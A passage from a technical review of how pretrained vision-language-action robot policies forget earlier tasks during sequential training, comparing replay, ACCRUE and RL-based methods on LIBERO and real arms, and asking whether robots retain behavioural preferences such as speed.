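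Wu and colleagues' progress labels leave out speed, as ProgAgent's do. Robometer reduces each video to eight frames, so a slow crossing and a fast one by the same route look almost identical. Its training pairs are called preferences, but they rank videos by how far the robot gets with the task, not by whether a particular person likes its style. One of its test tasks does restrict how the robot moves, by asking it to avoid an object, but the reported scores don't separate failures to avoid it from other failures. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer isn't trained to recognise dangerous states, and suggest adding a separate output for them.

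These limits come more from the labels than from the approach. A VLM could learn that "bring my tea slowly" and "bring my tea quickly" call for opposite rewards if its training data paired both slow and fast runs with each instruction, and if its input preserved speed. LIBERO-PeRM already has demonstrations of household tasks with stated preferences, so a similar benchmark for reward models seems feasible.

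People often leave their preferences unstated, however. If two residents both say "bring my tea" and only one of them minds the robot passing quickly, the reward model gets the same instruction from each and cannot satisfy both. It would need to know who is asking or what that person has said before, and none of the three models takes either as a separate input. A robot could add a remembered preference to the instruction, but it would have to update that memory as people changed their minds.

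## How much large pretrained robot policies forget

Researchers have retested large robot policies after sequential training far more often than they have reward models. The policy studies measure whether a robot can still do its old tasks, so they do not show whether a reward model retains what it learned from people.

Most large pretrained robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model and train it further to imitate large collections of robot demonstrations. π0.5, the model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on household preferences, is a VLA with about 2.7 billion parameters.

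### The LIBERO benchmark and negative backward transfer

Much of this work uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm learns tabletop tasks one after another. It has four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the arm always moves a black bowl to a plate, but the bowl starts in different places. In the Object suite, it puts different groceries in a basket. The Goal suite keeps the same objects in view and changes the instruction, for example from "turn on the stove" to "put the bowl on the plate". The fourth suite, called LIBERO-10 or LIBERO-Long, has the most varied scenes. An attempt counts as a success if the objects end up where the instruction requires.

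The usual measure of forgetting is negative backward transfer (NBT), for which a higher value means more forgetting. If c(k, m) is the success rate on task k after the robot has learned task m, and there are K tasks, then for each task:

NBT(k) = (1 / (K − k)) × the sum, over later tasks m = k + 1 to K, of (c(k, k) − c(k, m))

The reported NBT is the average over tasks. If a robot succeeds in 90% of attempts at a task when it is new, 70% after learning one more task and 50% after learning another, the NBT for that task is (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3. Backward transfer, which compares only the final score with the initial one, would be −0.4.

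### Pretraining and small amounts of replay

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, published in March 2026, compared two VLAs, π0 (an earlier relative of π0.5) and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, with three smaller policies trained from scratch. All five learned each suite's tasks in sequence by imitation, while replaying 1,000 stored steps from every earlier task, about 20% of that task's data. The table gives averages over the four suites.

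| Policy | Pretrained | Success rate | NBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | Yes | 0.919 | 0.027 |
| π0 | Yes | 0.768 | −0.016 |
| Diffusion policy | No | 0.696 | 0.127 |
| Transformer | No | 0.585 | 0.245 |
| Vision transformer | No | 0.508 | 0.193 |

The success rates seem to have been measured just after each task was learned, because in another run π0 had a success rate of 0.910 despite an NBT (negative backward transfer, where higher means more forgetting) of 0.696. The VLAs therefore forgot less even though they had learned more.

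With 100 stored steps per task (2%), the VLAs had an NBT of about 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for the small policies. The paper's introduction gives 2% as an example of a buffer size that often leads to zero forgetting, but these averages don't support that claim. With ten steps per task (0.2%), every policy forgot almost everything.

Without any replay, pretraining did not protect the VLAs from forgetting. π0 had an NBT of 0.696 on the Object suite and 0.562 on LIBERO-10, and GR00T had 0.752 and 0.758. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important parameters, barely helped, with NBTs between 0.543 and 0.766.

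With 20% replay, π0's architecture trained from scratch forgot no more than the pretrained version, but it succeeded less often on new tasks (0.655 against 0.863 over three suites). Its lower success rate left it less to lose, but that can't fully explain the result, because the small transformer had a similar success rate (0.678) and forgot more (an NBT of 0.191). Something about the larger architecture or its training also seems to have limited forgetting. Pretraining affected forgetting most when the replay buffer was small.

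### Skills that come back quickly

A robot that fails an old task may still have much of what it needs to do it. To test this, the researchers took π0 after it had learned a new task and forgotten the previous one. They kept its vision-language part, retrained the model on the forgotten task, and counted the training steps it needed to regain its earlier peak performance.

| Suite | π0: relearning steps as a share of the original | Small transformer |
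|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 6.6% | 136% |
| LIBERO-10 | 10.5% | 187% |
| Object | 6.7% | 180% |
| Goal | 6.2% | 33% |

The fast recovery suggests that π0's internal representation still contained useful information about the old task. In a related test, the researchers combined the vision-language part from one stage of training with the action-producing part from another. The newer vision-language part reduced performance on the old task more than the newer action part did, so most of the forgetting came from changes in how the model represented the scene and instruction.

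Part of the fast recovery may come from general practice, though, because the model had also learned another task in the meantime. Measuring how quickly a copy that had learned only the later task picks up the earlier one would show how much. Relearning also used all the original demonstrations. A household robot that had deleted them would need new ones from its owner, and until then it would behave as if it had lost the skill.

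### Ten tasks on real arms

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on physical robots. They trained π0.5 on five tasks for one arm, such as hanging a cup and folding a towel, and separately on five tasks for two arms. They scored attempts from 0 to 100, with partial credit for intermediate steps. The table shows backward transfer, where a negative number means forgetting.

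| Training | One arm: final score | One arm: backward transfer | Two arms: final score | Two arms: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no replay | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| In sequence, with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |
| All tasks together | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |

Replay therefore also worked on real arms. It even beat joint training with the same number of training steps, although much of the one-arm gap comes from one task, pressing a button, on which the jointly trained policy scored 33.3. All the runs used one random seed.

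The robot needed very little old data to limit forgetting. While it learned the fifth one-arm task, its buffer held 25 of the 500 demonstrations from each earlier task. The smallest buffer tested, nominally 0.2%, works out to one demonstration per task by the paper's formula, and backward transfer was still only −8.95. In LIBERO, the same percentage gave ten isolated steps, far less data than a whole demonstration, which may explain why the outcomes were so different.

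The robot also forgot less when it replayed old data more often. Backward transfer was −21.1 when 5% of training batches came from the buffer, +1.5 at 20%, and +8.68 at 50%, but at 50% the robot learned new tasks less well.

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting because their tasks are alike and may overlap with the pretraining data. Some studies also scale the robot's actions using statistics from the whole task sequence, including later tasks. These are good reasons for caution, but the measured difference between simulation and the real robot is modest. Without replay, losses were 69 to 81 points on the real robot and 56 to 76 points for π0 and GR00T in the LIBERO simulation. The real-robot figures also compare only the final score with the original, which tends to give a larger loss than averaging over all later stages.

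A harder sequence alternated between one-arm and two-arm tasks. The same replay settings led to severe losses on two-arm tasks, because training on one arm suppressed the outputs for the other arm. Raising the share of replay batches to 30% and drawing two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm ones brought average backward transfer to −2.7. Replay settings that work for one task sequence may therefore need retuning for another.

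### Similar scenes that require different actions

*Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (Du, Sun et al., 2026) reports a case where the pretrained model π0.5 forgot more than a small diffusion policy trained from scratch. On LIBERO's Goal suite with 1,000 stored steps in total, π0.5 had an NBT of 0.12 and the diffusion policy had 0.05. When the buffer held 1% of the old data, the values were 0.45 and 0.18.

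The first pair of results conflicts less with the March study than it seems to. A total of 1,000 steps leaves about 110 for each of nine earlier tasks, and with 100 per task the March study also found an NBT of 0.1 to 0.2 for VLAs. The results differ mainly for the small policies, which did much better here, possibly because Du and colleagues drew a fresh sample from all the old data before each new task, while the March study reused the same stored steps throughout. Resampling exposes a policy to more of the old data but requires keeping the full data set.

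Du and colleagues also showed that a few pairs of tasks cause most of the forgetting. Among 80 pairings of an old task with a new one, the worst five reduced success on the old task by an average of 20 points, while the other 75 had almost no effect. For example, after learning to put the bowl on the plate, the robot often grabbed the bowl when told to put the cream cheese in it. The scenes look alike and both instructions mention a bowl, but the tasks require different actions.

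Their method, AnchorER, looks for old data that would prevent such mix-ups. It finds new examples that the current policy represents much like old ones, keeps those for which the policy's action differs most from the demonstrated action, and retrieves the old examples most similar to them. Making these old examples 10% of the buffer reduced π0.5's NBT from 0.45 to 0.35. Removing the 10% of old data that best matched this description, and sampling 1,000 steps from the rest, raised its NBT from 0.12 to 0.35.

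Opposed preferences are likely to produce the same kind of conflict. A robot carrying tea and a robot carrying a ringing phone may see almost the same living room but need to move at different speeds. The closest physical test used three similar jars whose lids had to be turned anticlockwise, turned clockwise or lifted straight off. A policy trained from scratch with ordinary replay either forgot how to open an earlier jar or learned to open the second one poorly, while AnchorER raised overall success 1.7-fold.

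Replay can also leave large losses when the replayed data is incomplete or unrealistic. *RIFAR* compared several kinds of replay for its pretrained image-and-action model. On the Goal suite, the model's NBT was 99.3 points without replay, 15.8 with three stored demonstrations per task and 4.9 with ten. An earlier method stored no old demonstrations and generated its replay from old instructions and images of the current scene, which may not contain the objects an old task needs. Its NBT was 46.7 points. RIFAR's own replay, which starts from short stored clips, reduced NBT to 7.5 points.

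### How ACCRUE keeps old behaviour

In Kim and colleagues' ACCRUE experiments, ordinary replay failed for a different reason. In one sequence, a simulated robot learned to thread a nut, insert a peg and then mesh gears. Its NBT was 0.339 with replay and 0.028 with ACCRUE. By the end, it had lost 53 points on its earlier tasks with replay and 4 with ACCRUE.

The small network that refines the VLA's actions is called the actor, and the network that estimates their value is the critic. For each new task, ACCRUE goes through these steps:

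1. Fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of all tasks so far, then freeze it.
2. Start the actor and critic from their weights at the end of the previous task. A separate, permanently frozen network processes the camera images, so that old and new images have the same representation.
3. Run the previous actor on stored episodes from earlier tasks, and save the actions it chooses.
4. Let the robot practise the new task, and train the critic on that task alone.
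5. Train the actor on equal numbers of new and old examples. On new examples, it learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly without straying far from the VLA's proposal. On old examples, it learns to reproduce the saved actions.

The actor's loss is:

L(actor) = L(new task) + λ × the average of ‖new actor's action − saved action‖²

The baseline stored the same number of old episodes but trained the actor on the critic's unreliable estimates of those episodes. Also training ACCRUE's critic on the old episodes raised NBT only from 0.028 to 0.037, so most of the benefit seems to come from copying the saved actions.

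The VLA itself forgot little, which is consistent with the March study. Before any reinforcement learning, its NBT was 0.013 when it was fine-tuned on the new demonstrations and all the old ones. With 5% of the old demonstrations, the NBT rose to 0.163.

A real arm, with π0.5 as the VLA and 20 stored episodes per task, still completed every earlier task in at least 18 of 20 trials after each later stage. In the main simulated benchmark, keeping a separate actor and critic for each task worked about as well as ACCRUE, with final success rates of 0.919 and 0.917 respectively. ACCRUE's advantage there is that it stores only one actor and one critic for all tasks.

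*Dream to Remember*, also from October 2026, reached a similar conclusion about replay. It freezes the whole pretrained policy and trains a small module to choose the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. After sequential training on eight new LIBERO tasks, the module's performance on earlier ones dropped by 78.3 points. Holding its outputs steady on stored trajectories reduced the drop to 11.6 points. The paper's own method, which regenerates the old trajectories in a learned simulator from a few stored images, reduced it to 8.3 points.

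The table shows the main results as points lost on earlier tasks. Some losses are averaged over later stages and others are measured at the end, so small differences mean little.

| Source and test | What was trained | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models*, π0 on the Object suite | VLA, by imitation | 69.6 | −0.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues, real one-arm tasks | VLA, by imitation | 81.0 | −1.5 |
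| *RIFAR*, Goal suite, ten demonstrations per task | Image-and-action model, by imitation | 99.3 | 4.9 |
| Kim and colleagues, simulated five-part assembly | Actor and critic, by reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| *Dream to Remember*, new LIBERO tasks | Noise module, by reinforcement learning | 78.3 | 11.6 |

Replay worked well when it trained the policy on which actions to produce in old situations, either through demonstrations or by keeping its outputs steady. It helped little in the one case where a critic had to evaluate the old actions. This difference explains more of the variation in results than whether the test ran in simulation or on hardware.

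### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

*RL's Razor* (2025) offers a way to limit forgetting without old data. It claims that a fine-tuned model forgets more the further its outputs on the new task move from those of the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Online reinforcement learning tends to keep this distance small because the model trains on its own outputs and shifts probability towards those that succeed. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards the labelled answers, even if they are far from anything it would have produced.

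The paper's simplest experiment shows why this matters. A small network has to indicate whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and any digit of the right kind counts as correct. Suppose that for one image of an even digit, the starting network gives "2" a probability of 0.4, "4" a probability of 0.1 and odd digits the other 0.5. All the new networks below would be right every time:

| New network's answer | KL divergence from the starting network |
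|---|---|
| "2" with probability 0.8, "4" with probability 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Always "2" | 0.92 |
| Always "4" | 2.30 |

Discarding the wrong answers and keeping the right ones in the same proportions gives the first network, which is the closest perfect solution. The paper proves that a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to this solution if the reward is either right or wrong. The proof also assumes a finite set of outputs and a convex family of policies, which a large neural network may not satisfy. Supervised training in which every label is "4" would produce the last network.

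The researchers took a network that had learned to classify both digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. The divergence on digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. The best predictor measured the divergence in the opposite direction from the table and the proof, though both directions predicted forgetting well. In language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation.

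Supervised training could cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the researchers chose labels that minimized divergence from the starting model. The advantage therefore comes from staying close to that model, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The evidence for robots is more limited. The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter VLA, to pick up a can in simulation, then tested it on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning preserved the drawer skills better than supervised fine-tuning did when both were equally successful with the can. The researchers trained on only one new task and did not study methods like ACCRUE, which learn online but reuse older experience.

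Later results suggest that reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting. *Dream to Remember* used it to train low-rank updates to a policy on eight tasks in turn, inside a learned simulator. The policy learned from its own current behaviour, as *RL's Razor* recommends, yet forgetting reached 53.2 points and average success fell from 63.7% to 11.7%. If the proposed rule holds here, the policy must have moved far from its starting point, perhaps by exploiting errors in the simulator.

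Low forgetting can also be a sign of little learning. Kim and colleagues compared ACCRUE with a method that trains the VLA directly by reinforcement learning on its own current behaviour. That method led to less forgetting, with an NBT of 0.038 against 0.065 for ACCRUE. But its final success rate was 0.594, lower than both ACCRUE (0.917) and a VLA trained only on demonstrations (0.687).

### Completing a task without keeping its manners

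None of these studies tests whether a robot keeps to a speed limit or stays a certain distance from people. Zhu and colleagues come closest, deducting half a point when the robot knocks over a can and a full point when it picks up fruit in the wrong order. Putting two cans in a box earns up to four points, so a robot that knocks one over but still puts both away scores 3.5 points, or 87.5 out of 100. LIBERO's success rate would not reflect the knocked-over can.

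Some preferences about how a robot does a task may well survive. If the stored demonstrations show slow movement, replay trains the robot to move slowly as well as to finish the task, and ACCRUE's saved actions do include speed. The argument in *RL's Razor* also implies that a robot rewarded only for success should keep its old style wherever that style still works.

But training for success can unintentionally favour speed. Kim and colleagues' simulated tasks discount reward by a factor of 0.997 per step, so success after 100 steps is worth about 35% more than success after 200. A robot that learned to hurry would score just as well on a test that measured only success. The penalty for straying from the VLA's proposal limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

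The scaling of actions could also change how a robot behaves, even if its network stays the same. Zhu and colleagues found that robots learned best in sequence when the scale stayed fixed at the values from the first task. Suppose a policy's output of 0.5 moves the robot one centimetre per step under the first task's scale and two centimetres under the next. If the robot switched to the second scale, it would carry tea twice as fast and might still deliver it.

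A robot can succeed at a task while behaving badly along the way, as in the experiments of Hong and colleagues and the Spot robot's near collisions. A reward model like RoboReward, which scores only the final state, would not detect the bad behavior. Researchers could measure whether a robot forgets how to behave by recording its top speed and closest approach to a person in every trial, then calculating NBT on those measurements as well as on success.

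That test does not measure whether a policy's learned reward is forgotten. The VLAs trained by imitation never had a reward model, and the reward in ACCRUE is not learned but is a success signal from the simulator or a human operator.
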